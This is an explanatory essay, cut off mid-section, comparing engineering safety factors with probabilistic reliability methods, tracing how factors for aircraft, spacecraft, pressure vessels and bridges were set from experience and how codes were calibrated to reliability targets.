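# Safety factors and probabilistic risk models: how engineers set margins, and whether the margins carry over to systems with unknown failure modes

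## Two ways to allow for what engineers do not know

An engineer who designs a bridge, a crane or an aircraft wing has to decide how strong to make it without knowing exactly what loads it will bear or how strong the finished structure will be. There are two main ways to allow for this uncertainty. The older is to make the structure stronger than the calculation requires by a fixed multiple, the safety factor, whose size comes mostly from experience. The other is to calculate the probability that the structure will fail and keep that probability below an agreed target. Engineers use both every day, often in the same design code (the rulebook for a class of structures), but the two methods rely on different kinds of evidence.

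### A beam with a safety factor of two

Suppose a steel beam can carry 200 kilonewtons (kN), and its designer expects it to carry 100 kN, roughly the weight of ten tonnes. The load is what the structure has to bear, here 100 kN, and the resistance is the most it can bear before it fails in a specified way, here 200 kN. The safety factor is the ratio of resistance to load, here 2, and the safety margin is the difference, here 100 kN. *Safe Design* (Hansson 2006), a philosopher's account of engineering practice, gives the minimum distance between aircraft as an example of a safety margin. People also use the term loosely for any reserve between expected conditions and failure.

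The words "in a stated way" matter more than they seem to. A beam can fail in several ways, and engineers call each of them a failure mode. Dr. Drang (2025), in *Factors of safety*, an engineer whose doctorate was on structural reliability, lists the main ones for a beam under a vertical load:

- it bends so far that it does not spring back (plastic deformation);
- it moves sideways and twists, a danger mostly for tall, thin beams;
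- some long, thin part of it buckles although the beam as a whole does not;
- a bolt or weld gives way where the beam joins something else.

Each failure mode has its own resistance and therefore its own safety factor. If the 200 kN refers to bending, and the bolts at the ends would break at 150 kN, then the factor is 2 against bending and 1.5 against bolt failure. The lower factor matters more for safety because the bolts would break first. A mode that nobody has thought of has no factor, because nobody has worked out a resistance for it.

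ISO's *General principles on reliability for structures* (2015), an international standard for the committees that draft design codes, counts inadequate serviceability as failure, as well as collapse. A floor beam that sags until the doors jam has therefore failed, even if it would never break.

A "factor of 2" can also mislead if the load it applies to is not stated. In Hansson's example, a bridge with a factor of 2 should resist twice the largest load it will meet in practice. A factor of 2 on the average load would give a much smaller margin.

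### The same beam as two curves

A beam that can carry 100 kN is not good enough for a load of 100 kN, because both values vary. Steel differs from batch to batch, and the load on a floor depends on who moves in and what they bring. The load and the resistance can each be drawn as a probability distribution, a curve showing how likely the different values are. If the load curve peaks at 100 kN and the resistance curve at 200 kN, the beam is usually far stronger than it needs to be. But the upper end of the load curve overlaps the lower end of the resistance curve, so an unusually weak beam can fail under an unusually heavy load.

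The failure probability is the chance that the load exceeds the resistance. To calculate it, take each possible load in turn, find the chance that the resistance is lower than that load, weight it by how likely the load is, and add everything up:

$$P_f = P(R < L) = \int F_R(x)\, f_L(x)\, dx$$

Here $R$ is the resistance, $L$ the load, $F_R(x)$ the chance that the resistance is below $x$, and $f_L(x)$ the height of the load curve at $x$. The formula assumes that the beam's strength is independent of the load on it. Equivalently, the beam fails when the margin, $R - L$, is negative.

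If both curves are normal distributions, the familiar bell shape, there is a shortcut, which Li, Valdebenito and colleagues (2026), in *Aleatory and epistemic uncertainty in reliability analysis*, use for their own small example. Divide the average margin by the standard deviation of the margin (a measure of its spread):

$$\beta = \frac{\mu_R - \mu_L}{\sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_L^2}}, \qquad P_f = \Phi(-\beta)$$

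The $\mu$'s are the averages, the $\sigma$'s are the standard deviations, and $\Phi$ gives the area under a standard bell curve to the left of a point. The quantity $\beta$ is the reliability index, which many codes give instead of the probability.

If the beam's resistance has a standard deviation of 15 kN and the load has a standard deviation of 20 kN, the margin averages 100 kN with a standard deviation of 25 kN, so $\beta$ is 4 and the failure probability is about 1 in 32,000. If both standard deviations double and the averages stay the same, the safety factor is still 2, but $\beta$ falls to 2 and the failure probability rises to about 1 in 44. To get back to 1 in 32,000 with the larger standard deviations, the designer would have to raise the average resistance to 300 kN, which is a safety factor of 3.

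It is also the main argument for calculating probabilities. *Safety, Reliability and Structural Design*, a paper in the library of the American Society of Civil Engineers, treats the safety factor as a distribution, the quotient of two varying quantities. On that view, a single value of the factor has no engineering significance beyond marking where the distribution lies, and the probability of failure should replace it. The arithmetic above supports the first claim. Whether the probability should replace the factor depends on whether anyone can know the curves, and Dr. Drang concedes that a true calculation needs more information about them than engineers typically have.

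The Joint Committee on Structural Safety (JCSS), which publishes standard distributions for loads and materials, treats a probability like the beam's 1 in 32,000 as a degree of belief, the best available expression of what a large group of experts know. In *Annex D*, it rejects the more natural reading for structural design, that about one of 32,000 such beams would fail, because in almost all cases the data are too scarce. The committee adds that its figures leave out gross errors, or blunders, which are one of the main reasons why calculated probabilities and actual failure rates differ. For this reason, engineers often speak of a notional probability, which is used to compare designs and should not be used to predict how many structures will fail. Vrouwenvelder, Beck and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretation of probability in structural safety*, report that engineers still dispute the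 interpretation after more than fifty years of use.

### Scatter and ignorance

The curves are wide for two reasons. Some of the width comes from *aleatory* uncertainty, which is scatter in the world. Beams from the same mill differ in strength, and would still differ if the engineer knew everything about the mill. The rest comes from *epistemic* uncertainty, which is the engineer's ignorance. The engineer may have tested only a few beams, or simplified the formula for bending strength. Li and colleagues describe aleatory uncertainty as a property of the structure and epistemic uncertainty as belonging to the person analysing it. Their example is wind on a building. The wind is random, but engineers know its long-term statistics only from past records. Longer records improve that knowledge but do not make the wind less random.

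This kind of ignorance can matter a good deal. Suppose the figure of 15 kN for the scatter in the beam's resistance came from a handful of tests, and the true figure is 20 kN. The failure probability is then about 1 in 4,900, more than six times the 1 in 32,000 calculated for the same beam.

The two kinds are less distinct than their definitions suggest, as ISO acknowledges in a note. Before a beam is rolled, its strength is uncertain because strength varies from beam to beam. Once the beam is in place, its strength is a fixed but unknown number, and a test could narrow it down. If the beam holds 180 kN for an hour without damage, the engineer can discard the part of the resistance curve below 180 kN. Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen (2009), in *Aleatory or epistemic?*, therefore make the distinction depend on the modeller. An uncertainty is epistemic if the modeller sees a way to reduce it with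 more data or better models, and aleatory if not. This is probably the most usable definition, though it oddly allows two engineers to classify the same uncertainty differently and both be right.

Specialists disagree about whether to keep the two kinds of uncertainty separate. Vrouwenvelder (2014), in *Reliability based structural design*, a survey of the field, favours treating both as degrees of belief, because the engineer can then combine them in one coherent decision and update the result as information comes in. Li and colleagues warn that combining them can bias the analysis and lead people to misread its results. For the beam, the first approach gives a single probability between 1 in 32,000 and 1 in 4,900, and the second reports the range. The single number is more convenient for deciding whether a stronger beam is worth the cost, but the range is better for deciding whether to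 pay for more tests, since it shows how much of the uncertainty they could remove.

Both approaches start from a formula for the resistance and a pair of curves. If the formula describes the wrong failure mode, refining the curves will not help.

### Risk and uncertainty

Economists and decision theorists make another distinction, which is easy to confuse with the one just described. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) reserved "risk" for uncertainty that people can measure and "uncertainty" for the kind they cannot. In decision theory, a decision is *under risk* when the probabilities of the possible outcomes are known, and *under uncertainty* when they are unknown or known too imprecisely. Hansson illustrates risk with the roulette table and uncertainty with a choice between two dinner parties. Uncertainty also covers the worse case in which the possible outcomes themselves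 are unknown, so there is nothing to assign probabilities to.

(The vocabulary is a nuisance. Safety analysts mostly use "risk" for something else, the probability of an accident multiplied by its severity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces that use in risk analysis to the Reactor Safety Study, an American report of 1975 on nuclear power plants.)

Scatter and ignorance are two reasons engineers may not know something, and either can be present in a decision under risk, where there are probabilities to calculate with, or under uncertainty, where there are not. An engineer who does not know the exact scatter in steel strength, for example, can still put a reasonable distribution on it, and the problem then looks like a decision under risk. Hansson thinks this happens all the time. He argues that, strictly, only idealised cases such as fair dice have known probabilities, and that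 people who decide "under risk" have chosen to simplify the problem by treating its probabilities as known.

How much the simplification matters depends on the item. For a component with a long service history, it may matter little. Hansson gives harder cases, such as how people will behave around a new design. Drivers with better brakes have driven faster or braked later, and no one could have put a meaningful number on that beforehand. His last category is new types of failure that nobody could foresee, so the engineer cannot widen a probability curve for them or include them in a list of outcomes.

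Vrouwenvelder sorts hazards into those that designers foresee and deal with, those known in principle but unrecognised or ignored, and those that are unknown or unforeseeable. He considers wholly unknown hazards very rare in structural engineering, and forgotten or underestimated ones more important. This is somewhat reassuring for builders, because a better checklist can catch a forgotten hazard. But his judgement is about a field in which people have watched structures fail for a very long time, and there is no obvious reason to expect the same proportions in a young field.

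### Where engineers use each method

Dr. Drang says mechanical engineers still use plain safety factors, probably because the loads they deal with are varied and hard to measure. Dr. Drang adds that they can at least test prototypes, whereas people rarely construct a building just to test it to failure. Toxicologists also use safety factors, but as divisors. *Reasoning with Safety Factor Rules* explains that they divide a result from mice, for example, to get a reasonable estimate for humans.

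Engineers typically use explicit probabilities where failure would have severe consequences and the authorities want a stated target. Nuclear engineering is the classic case. Flage, Aven and colleagues (2014) trace the use of probabilistic analysis as the basis of risk assessment to the Reactor Safety Study. Dutch flood defences are another example. According to TU Delft's *Lecture Notes CIE4130*, the Netherlands introduced standards in 2014 that set a tolerable failure probability for each dike segment, and engineers have to design future reinforcements to meet them.

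Most modern structural codes combine the two. The designer applies several partial factors, each tied to one source of uncertainty, and the people who write the code set the sizes of these factors partly by calculating probabilities. Dr. Drang gives typical American values: 1.2 on the weight of the structure, which is fairly predictable, 1.6 on floor loads, which can change, and 0.90 on the bending resistance of steel. Suppose that 40 of the beam's 100 kN are the weight of the structure and 60 are floor load, and that all these figures are the nominal values that the standards prescribe. The factored load is then $1.2 \times 40 + 1.6 \times 60 = 144$ kN and the factored resistance is $0.90 \times 200 = 180$ kN, so the beam passes. The weakest beam that would pass has a nominal resistance of $144 / 0.90 = 160$ kN, so for this mixture of loads the partial factors amount to an overall safety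 factor of 1.6.

ISO calls this the semi-probabilistic approach and ranks two others above it. In a reliability-based design, the engineer calculates the failure probability directly and compares it with a target. In a risk-informed design, the engineer also weighs the consequences of failure, including deaths, environmental damage and financial loss, though ISO notes that not all national codes accept this. *Reliability background of the Eurocodes* (2024), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, covers partial factors, fuller probabilistic methods and how they relate. Vrouwenvelder claims no more than that code writers have calibrated the factors to reliability targets "to some extent".

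In *Should probabilistic design replace safety factors?*, Doorn and Hansson conclude that it should not. They consider the two methods complementary, and find probabilistic assessment most useful for setting priorities and judging the effect of a given safety measure. This seems right for ordinary structures, and the codes already do more or less this, but complementary methods can still share a weakness.

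Engineers trust a safety factor because they have used it for decades to build the same kind of thing, and few have failed. A calculated probability depends on its inputs, which are the curves, the formula for resistance and the list of failure modes. *Basis of uncertainty modelling*, from JCSS, makes explicit that the probability holds only for the population of structures those inputs describe. Both kinds of support can fail at once when engineers build something new. Dr. Drang's examples are the Tacoma Narrows Bridge, which a steady wind shook to pieces in 1940, and the Liberty ships of the Second World War, some of whose hulls cracked in a brittle way. He argues that the whole profession, rather than particular engineers, had missed a failure mode in each case, because it did not understand the load on the bridge or one type of strength in the ships. What justifies a safety factor or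 a failure probability when nobody has yet seen how the thing will fail? Bridge builders can at least draw on experience with many earlier bridges, but people who apply the same methods to a new chemical, a bank's portfolio or an AI model have to say what takes the place of that record.

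## How experience fixed the numbers

Bridge builders can draw on a record of well over a century of slow trial and error. Engineers choose a safety factor, at first mostly by judgement, then build many similar things to it and watch for failures. If too many fail, they raise the factor or correct whatever else was at fault. If hardly any fail, someone eventually points out that the product is heavier or more expensive than it needs to be, and they lower the factor. Once the value settles, a committee writes it into a code, and the next generation of engineers starts from there. Setting a number by its record in use, instead of deriving it from theory, is called empirical calibration.

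Wayne Hale, who had managed the Space Shuttle programme, gives safety factors of 11 for elevator cables, 4 for the Shuttle's ground equipment, 1.5 for aircraft and often 1.25 for rockets that carry only cargo (*Factors of Safety*, 2008). He says the numbers came from experience and from failures, and that some are "simply by guess and by golly". Weight explains much of the range. Making an elevator cable heavier costs little, but a heavy rocket may not reach orbit, so rocket builders pay for more analysis and testing and accept a lower factor.

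William Rankine, a professor of engineering at Glasgow, included tables of safety factors in his manuals of the 1850s and 1860s. For metal of ordinary good quality, he gave a factor of about 3 under a steady load and 6 under a moving one. The 3 was a matter of judgement, but the doubling has a basis in mechanics, since a load that arrives suddenly can strain a bar about twice as much as the same load lowered gently.

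Engineers then learned from railway axles that a failure does not always call for a bigger safety factor. Axles that had carried their loads for years were breaking without warning. August Wöhler, an engineer on a Prussian railway, built machines that loaded test pieces repeatedly until they broke. He found that enough repetitions could break a part at a stress far below the one needed to break it in a single pull. Once engineers understood this effect, called fatigue, they could set a separate limit for repeated loads instead of raising the general factor and hoping that was enough.

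### How aircraft came to have a factor of 1.5

In September 1900 Wilbur Wright wrote to his father that he was building his machine to hold about five times his weight. *Factor of Safety* (Muller and Schmid, 1978), a history by two US Air Force engineers, follows American practice from there. For the crucial years it relies mainly on accounts by two men who helped write the rules, A. Epstein of the Army Air Corps and F. R. Shanley of the Civil Aeronautics Administration.

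In the 1920s designers worked with load factors, which give the load on an aircraft as a multiple of its weight. A typical civil aircraft had to survive a load factor of about 6, or 6 g. People generally assumed that pilots would use about half the load an aircraft could withstand, so the safety factor was nominally 2.0, but no rule limited pilots to that. In 1924 James Doolittle pulled up sharply in a pursuit aircraft (a fighter) at 162.5 miles per hour and recorded 7.8 g. Its designers had allowed for 8.5 g, so the ratio of design load to actual load was about 1.1. The Air Corps later raised the design load factor for pursuit aircraft to 12.

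The figure of 1.5 entered Air Corps requirements in 1930, but only for the tail. The existing rules for tail loads were admittedly arbitrary, so engineers began calculating the load over the whole range of flight angles and adding 50 per cent.

Flight tests of the PW-9, a Boeing pursuit aircraft, produced evidence on the same point, but two reports interpreted it differently. The measured tail loads were two-thirds of the design loads. One report assumed that the factor should be 2.0 and concluded that the design loads were too low. The other assumed it should be 1.5 and concluded that the requirements were about right. Muller and Schmid point out that nobody could have justified either value statistically. The tests measured how hard pilots flew, which could not determine how much reserve strength the aircraft needed.

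Opinion nevertheless moved towards a safety factor of 1.5. Epstein recalled that aircraft were reaching two-thirds of their ultimate load factor, and sometimes more, without structural damage. In March 1934 the Air Corps made 1.5 a general requirement, and the civil authorities adopted it that year. Epstein later described the factor's origin as "an opinion of what was representative of service flight operations".

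Aircraft kept the same strength when the safety factor fell from 2.0 to 1.5. For a pursuit aircraft designed to survive 12 g, the permitted load would have been 6 g with a factor of 2.0 and was 8 g with a factor of 1.5. Shanley favoured the lower factor partly because it kept permitted loads high, and he noted that it imposed no penalty on existing designs. Experience had shown that aircraft of a certain strength survived the way pilots flew them, and the factor of 1.5 expressed that relationship as a number afterwards.

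In setting the number, engineers also had to decide which loads to leave out. The PW-9 had reached 9 g against a design value of 12, a ratio of 1.33. To keep a factor of 1.5 above the highest load on record, designers would have had to design for 15.75 g. The engineers rejected this because of the added weight, and accepted that some manoeuvres would use up part of the reserve.

Another explanation for the factor of 1.5, that it came from the properties of aluminium, does not fit the strength of the alloy in common use at the time. *White Paper on Factors of Safety*, a NASA review by Raju, Stadler and colleagues (2012), says that by 1932 there was evidence that parts of successful aircraft did not yield, meaning that they did not bend permanently. It says 1.5 became the factor because the common alloy, 17ST, broke at 1.5 times the stress at which it yielded. But Modlin and Zipay (2014), in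 *The 1.5 & 1.4 Ultimate Factors of Safety for Aircraft & Spacecraft*, reprint strengths from a 1940 aircraft handbook in which plain 17ST sheet breaks at 55,000 pounds per square inch (psi) and yields at 32,000, a ratio of 1.72. The newer alloy 24ST had a ratio of 1.55, but the Air Corps had already adopted 1.5 for tails when it began to use 24ST. Modlin and Zipay overstate slightly in saying that the other materials of the time did not have a ratio of 1.5, since their own table gives 1.53 for one common steel and 1.52 for spruce in bending. Such ratios probably made 1.5 easier to accept, as Muller and Schmid also conclude.

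The present American rule for large civil aircraft, FAR 25.303, keeps the factor of 1.5. Unless another rule specifies a different factor, designers must multiply the limit load, the largest load expected in service, by 1.5 to get the ultimate load, which the structure must withstand without breaking. The evidence for 1.5 is much better now than in 1934, because manufacturers have built to it for some ninety years. But that record is evidence for the whole practice, including how engineers define the limit load, test materials and inspect aircraft, and nobody has tested the factor separately.

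### How 1.4 reached spacecraft

Around 1960, US Air Force engineers planning a crewed spaceplane, the X-20 Dyna-Soar, chose a safety factor of 1.4 instead of 1.5 for the large boosters that would launch it, to save weight. *The Ultimate Factor of Safety for Aircraft and Spacecraft*, by Zipay, Modlin and Larsen, explains that they also required a factor of 1.1 against yielding because they were unsure how large pressure vessels would behave under the combined loads and temperatures of flight. The engineers meant both factors for that booster only.

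NASA's spaceflight programmes adopted the factor of 1.4 but lowered the yield factor to 1.0. If a metal yields at 75 per cent of its breaking stress, a part that just meets the factor of 1.4 will start to yield at 1.05 times the limit load (0.75 × 1.4). That part satisfies the later rule but would have failed the original one.

Zipay and colleagues say that NASA compensated for the lower factor with other safeguards, such as updating the flight software on launch day to suit the winds. In 1996 NASA published 1.4 in an agency-wide standard, based on the consensus of structural engineers from its centres. It did so mostly for administrative reasons, because practice differed between centres and contractors had to verify identical hardware under different criteria. Twelve years later, Hale wrote that the reason for 1.4 was "lost in time".

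Designers applied a factor of 2.0 for untested parts even further outside its original use. Early in the Shuttle programme, engineers agreed that some Air Force payloads that had already passed tests to their ultimate loads could be modified without a new test if calculations showed a factor of 2.0. Other programmes also used 2.0 for particular untested structures. Designers came to believe that the factor allowed them to skip testing in general, until the requirements for a later NASA programme stated that no factor does so.

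In the 1950s the Air Force and the Navy openly disagreed about the factor for a joint missile specification. Their committee "resolved" the dispute (the quotation marks are Muller and Schmid's) by leaving the number out and letting each user insert one. The version published in 1959 gave a factor of 1.25. In these cases a committee or a design office chose the number first, and the record of use came later, if at all. That is acceptable as the first step of the loop, but a number at that stage is not yet based on experience, even if it looks the same as one that is.

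### Pressure vessels, from 5 to 3.5

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) has adjusted its factor for boilers and pressure vessels more deliberately. Designers divide a metal's tensile strength, the stress at which it breaks when pulled, by this factor to get the highest stress they may use. ASME appointed a committee to write rules in 1911, and the foreword to its 1943 code lists "advances in design and material and the evidence of experience" among the things the committee took into account. Most of the history here comes from a guide to the boiler rules by Bernstein and Yoder (1998), which the Oak Ridge National Laboratory reprints in part (ORNL, 2017). One step comes from a discussion on an engineering forum (jharris3, *1949 Code Allowables*) and is less certain.

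| Period | Factor on tensile strength | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Before the Second World War | 5 | None |
| During the war | 4 | To save steel |
| Late 1940s (forum only) | 5 | Return to the pre-war level |
| From 1950 (forum only) | 4 | Presumably few problems with wartime vessels |
| From 1998 | 3.5 | Better analysis, design and inspection; foreign competition |

The forum's figures support the return to 5. The code allowed a stress of 13,750 psi for one grade of steel in 1943, 11,000 in 1949 and 13,750 again in 1952. The higher value is exactly 1.25 times the lower, which fits a factor that went from 4 to 5 and back. If so, the vessels built during the war tested the lower factor in a way the committee would probably not have chosen. Manufacturers used that factor because steel was short, and apparently too little went wrong in service to justify a factor of 5.

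The 1998 reduction took more argument. Most other countries based their allowable stresses on yield strength alone, so their manufacturers could use thinner walls, and American firms were losing market share abroad. In 1996 ASME's committees asked a research council to study whether the factor could safely be lowered. The council reviewed the improvements in construction since the early 1940s and supported lowering it. By mid-1998 ASME had lowered the factor to 3.5 for a limited group of materials, using a quick procedure for changing the code. Some local authorities hesitated to accept the change.

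Lowering the factor from 4 to 3.5 raises the allowable stress by 14 per cent, but Bernstein and Yoder expected few materials to gain that much, because a separate limit based on yield strength would apply first. That limit had also loosened, from 5/8 of the yield strength to 2/3, over a long period that began in the late 1970s. The committee had required manufacturers to run quality control systems since 1973. New data also sometimes led the committee to lower the allowable stresses at high temperature, occasionally by a lot.

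Stricter inspection can justify a smaller safety factor, even where failure would be more dangerous. Course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare give a factor of 3 for nuclear components and 5 for heating boilers under ASME's rules. The notes explain that the code requires fewer quality checks on heating boilers and makes up for this with thicker metal. An engineer who used the factor of 3 without the checks would leave out the more important part of the rule.

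Bernstein and Yoder believe the safety record of ASME equipment has vindicated the methods in all but a few instances, but they are explaining a code to its users and give no failure rates. This is still probably the clearest case of the feedback loop working as it should. The steps were small and decades apart, and most had a stated reason.

### What the loop needs

Engineers need many units to set margins from experience, because a few successes are very little evidence about a failure that happens once in ten thousand cases. Boilers and aircraft exist in great numbers. The units also have to be alike, or the success of one is weak evidence about another.

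People have to notice the failures and find out why they happened. Zipay and colleagues list seven airliners that broke up in flight between 1963 and 1991 under loads beyond the design limit. Six had flown into a storm, a tornado or violent turbulence. In the seventh, a Lauda Air Boeing 767, a device for slowing the aircraft on the runway had deployed by accident in the air. A stronger wing might have helped against turbulence, but the obvious remedy for the 767 was to stop the device from deploying in flight. Counting all seven accidents together would therefore have been a poor way to judge whether a safety factor of 1.5 was enough.

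The design has to change slowly enough for its record to remain relevant. After a committee has collected twenty years of experience with a kind of vessel, manufacturers should still be making roughly that kind. The design can still change, as aircraft do with every generation, but each change has to be small enough for old failures to be a fair guide to new ones.

Finally, experience can correct a safety factor only if each loss is small enough for society to bear and learn from. Such losses can still be grim, since boiler makers and airlines learned partly from accidents that killed people. If even one failure would be intolerable, engineers can't wait for several to show them how to correct the factor.

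Even when all this holds, engineers are under constant pressure to lower the factor to save weight and cost, while only a failure, or the fear of one, pushes them to raise it. During a long period without failures, the factor can therefore drift down even though nobody has learned anything new about the structure. Muller and Schmid remark that it is hard to judge how much less safe a factor of 1.4 is than one of 1.5, so engineers can easily give up a little reserve without knowing what it was for.

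### When success misleads

Henry Petroski, an engineer and historian at Duke University, argued in *To Engineer Is Human* (1985) and *Design Paradigms* (1994) that engineers learn more from failures than from successes. When a bridge stands, they learn that it was strong enough for the loads it has met so far, but not which of its features kept it standing or how close it is to failing in some way that nobody has calculated. The next designer sees a success and makes the span longer or the deck thinner. The calculated safety factor for the familiar failure modes may stay the same while the reserve against an unfamiliar one shrinks.

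Petroski drew on *Structural accidents and their causes*, in which Sibly and Walker (1977) studied major bridge failures. They found that designers tended to be cautious with the first bridges of a new type, and that an effect which hardly mattered in those bridges grew more important as later designers built larger ones. Eventually it caused a bridge to collapse, even though the designer had provided the strength that accepted methods required. Petroski made a series of five such cases well known.

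| Collapse | Type of bridge | What engineers had underestimated | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dee, England, 1847 | Cast-iron girder with wrought-iron ties | Sideways twisting of the girder (disputed) | |
| Tay, Scotland, 1879 | Iron truss on tall piers | Wind | 32 |
| Quebec, Canada, 1907 | Steel cantilever | Buckling of large compression members | 28 |
| Tacoma Narrows, United States, 1940 | Suspension | Motion of the deck in wind | 33 |
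| Milford Haven, Wales, 1970 | Steel box girder | Buckling of thin plates during construction | 30 |

Quebec fits the account well. Its designers lengthened the main span from 1,600 to 1,800 feet without properly revising their estimate of the bridge's own weight, and they allowed unusually high stresses in the steel. The lower compression members buckled during construction, and 75 workers died. Tacoma Narrows fits too, since designers had been making suspension decks lighter and narrower for years. The Tay Bridge is a weaker example. Its designer had made no special allowance for wind, but the inquiry also blamed bad castings and poor maintenance, which can be explained without assuming that the profession was overconfident. Some later investigators think a fatigue crack, rather than twisting, caused the Dee bridge to fail.

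The intervals between the failures, which average about 31 years, have attracted more attention than the mechanism. Petroski, like Sibly and Walker, connected them with the length of a career. Engineers who remember why the early designs were cautious retire, and their successors learn the method but not the concerns behind it.

Is the regularity real? Take the first and last collapses as fixed, 123 years apart, and scatter three others at random between them. The probability that no gap is shorter than 28 years is

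$$\left(1 - \frac{4 \times 28}{123}\right)^3 \approx 0.0007,$$

or about 1 in 1,400. On the face of it, luck is a poor explanation.

But this calculation assumes the five were the only candidates, and there were many others. A suspension bridge at Angers in France collapsed under marching soldiers in 1850. An iron truss failed at Ashtabula, Ohio, in 1876, and another at Münchenstein in Switzerland in 1891, where the investigation led to important work on buckling. A welded bridge at Hasselt in Belgium failed by brittle fracture in 1938. The Silver Bridge on the Ohio River fell in 1967 because of a crack in a single link. The case that Münchenstein and Hasselt exposed something the profession did not understand is at least as strong as the case for the Tay, and including either would break the pattern.

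For a rough estimate of the effect of choosing which collapses to count, suppose twenty were eligible between 1847 and 1970. There are 1,140 ways to pick three of them, and if each set has a 1 in 1,400 chance of being as evenly spaced as the famous one, luck alone would produce about 0.8 such sets on average. Twenty is a guess, and with ten the expected number drops to less than 0.1. Sibly and Walker also looked for prominent failures of distinct bridge types, which is a sensible rule and leaves less freedom than picking any three. But the bridges were sorted into types after the collapses, so the 1 in 1,400 odds are not a reliable measure of how unlikely the pattern was.

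Petroski also made a prediction, which is a better test. He suggested that the next case was due around 2000 and thought that cable-stayed bridges were a likely type. In June 2000 London's Millennium Bridge, a footbridge, swayed so much under its first crowds that its operators closed it within days. The date was right, and the cause fit the pattern, since designers had neglected the tendency of walkers to fall into step with a sideways motion and so make it worse. But it was a shallow suspension bridge, it did not collapse, and nobody died. If alarming movement counts, the earlier list should also include other bridges that moved alarmingly, which would make it much longer and less regular.

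There is little evidence for the thirty-year interval but considerably better evidence for the mechanism, at least for Quebec and Tacoma Narrows. The mechanism doesn't require thirty years. The neglected effect should appear sooner when designers extend a type of structure quickly, and it may never appear if they barely change the design. ASME's factor fell from 5 to 3.5 over more than half a century without any comparable disaster in Bernstein and Yoder's history, probably because the vessels changed little while analysis and inspection improved. At Quebec, the span and the allowed stresses increased together, and engineers had no record of compression members that size.

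## How building codes turn past practice into reliability targets

A safety factor that has survived decades of use must provide some level of reliability, but engineers cannot determine that level from the factor itself. Until the 1960s, an American designer might keep the calculated stress in a steel member below 60 per cent of the stress at which it would yield, a safety factor of 5/3. Bruce Ellingwood, who led the work on a replacement, describes the old method in *Probability-Based Load Criteria for Structural Design*, a short history from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He writes that nobody knew how likely such a structure was to fail, and that the 5/3 was a value judgment the standard's writers had made from experience. Ellingwood and his colleagues set out to calculate the reliability that such judgments had produced, and then to write load rules that would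 provide about the same reliability more evenly.

### Deriving the reliability index

Their measure was the reliability index, β, the average safety margin divided by its standard deviation. The formula for it follows from the definition of the margin, $M = R - L$. The average of a difference is the difference of the averages. If resistance and load vary independently, their variances (the squares of their standard deviations) add up, since scatter in either one makes the margin more uncertain. So

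$$\mu_M = \mu_R - \mu_L, \qquad \sigma_M = \sqrt{\sigma_R^2 + \sigma_L^2}$$

Dividing the average margin by its standard deviation gives β. If the resistance and the load both follow normal distributions, so does the margin, and a margin of zero lies β standard deviations below the average. The failure probability is therefore the area under the bell curve below zero, $\Phi(-\beta)$.

A beam might have an average resistance of 200 kN and an average load of 100 kN, with standard deviations of 20 kN and 25 kN respectively. The margin then averages 100 kN with a standard deviation of 32 kN, so β is 3.12 and the failure probability is about 0.0009, or 1 in 1,100. If the standard deviation of the load rises to 40 kN, β falls to 2.24 and the failure probability rises to about 0.013, or 1 in 79, although the ratio of the averages is still 2. Raising the average resistance to 240 kN would bring β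 back to about 3.1.

The same calculation shows how to split one safety factor into partial factors. A beam can fail at many combinations of load and resistance, but one combination is the most likely, and engineers call it the checking point. For normal distributions it lies at

$$R^* = \mu_R - \beta\,\frac{\sigma_R^2}{\sigma_M}, \qquad L^* = \mu_L + \beta\,\frac{\sigma_L^2}{\sigma_M}$$

For the first beam, both formulas give 161 kN. A designer could therefore get the same β by multiplying the average load by 1.61 and the average resistance by 0.80, and requiring the second product to be at least as large as the first. For the beam with the more variable load and the average resistance of 240 kN, the factors are 2.12 and 0.88. The load now causes most of the uncertainty, so its factor moves further from 1, while the factor on the resistance moves closer to 1. (Codes apply their factors to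 nominal values instead of averages, so the published numbers differ.)

Engineers also use a version for lognormal distributions, which are skewed and never go below zero. If $V_R$ and $V_L$ are the standard deviations as fractions of the averages, then approximately

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(\mu_R/\mu_L)}{\sqrt{V_R^2 + V_L^2}}$$

This version calculates β by taking the logarithm of the ratio of the averages, a kind of safety factor, and dividing it by the combined scatter. For the first beam, β is about 2.6 instead of 3.12, which suggests how much the result depends on the choice of curve.

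### One factor, unequal safety

In 1980 the US National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) published the group's results in a report usually known as SP 577, which Ellingwood wrote with Theodore Galambos, James MacGregor and Allin Cornell. SP 577 compares two concrete roofs designed for the same snow load and allowable stresses. One is a heavy slab on beams, and the other is a much lighter folded plate. The heavy roof is less likely to fail because most of the load it carries is its own weight, which engineers can estimate far more precisely than the weight of future snow.

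Suppose that the roof's own weight makes up three-quarters of the load on the heavy roof and one-quarter on the light one, and snow makes up the rest. SP 577 gives a scatter of about 10 per cent for weight and 26 per cent for snow. If resistance has a scatter of 13 per cent and the average resistance is twice the average load for both roofs, β is about 3.6 for the heavy roof and 3.1 for the light one, which corresponds to failure probabilities of roughly 1 in 6,000 and 1 in 900.

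J. Michael Duncan, a geotechnical engineer, made the same objection to practice in his field, where engineers often apply one customary safety factor to conditions they understand to very different degrees. If the soil under one dam has been thoroughly tested and the soil properties under another are mostly guesswork, using a factor of 1.5 for both would give the dams quite different reliabilities.

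A single safety factor works worst when two loads oppose each other. In another example from SP 577, the weight of a tall structure compresses its base at 400 psi, and the design wind pulls on one side of the base at 500 psi. The net tension is 100 psi, half of the 200 psi the material can take, so the safety factor appears to be 2. But if the wind stress rises by only 20 per cent, to 600 psi, the net tension doubles and reaches the material's full strength. According to the report, this is the usual explanation for the failure of the Ferrybridge cooling towers in England.

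Partial factors deal with this directly. The designer multiplies the weight by 0.9, because it helps the structure, and the wind load by 1.3, because it harms the structure. The net tension is then 290 psi, which shows that the structure is too weak.

### Calibrating the American code

Ellingwood's group began by collecting data on loads and strengths. For a common type of steel beam, they combined three sources of error. Beams in tests were on average 1.02 times as strong as the formula predicted, with a scatter of 6 per cent. The steel was on average 1.05 times its specified strength, with a scatter of 10 per cent. The dimensions were right on average, with a scatter of 5 per cent. Multiplying the averages shows that the beam is on average 1.07 times as strong as its nominal value, and taking the square root of the sum of the squared scatters gives an overall scatter of 13 per cent.

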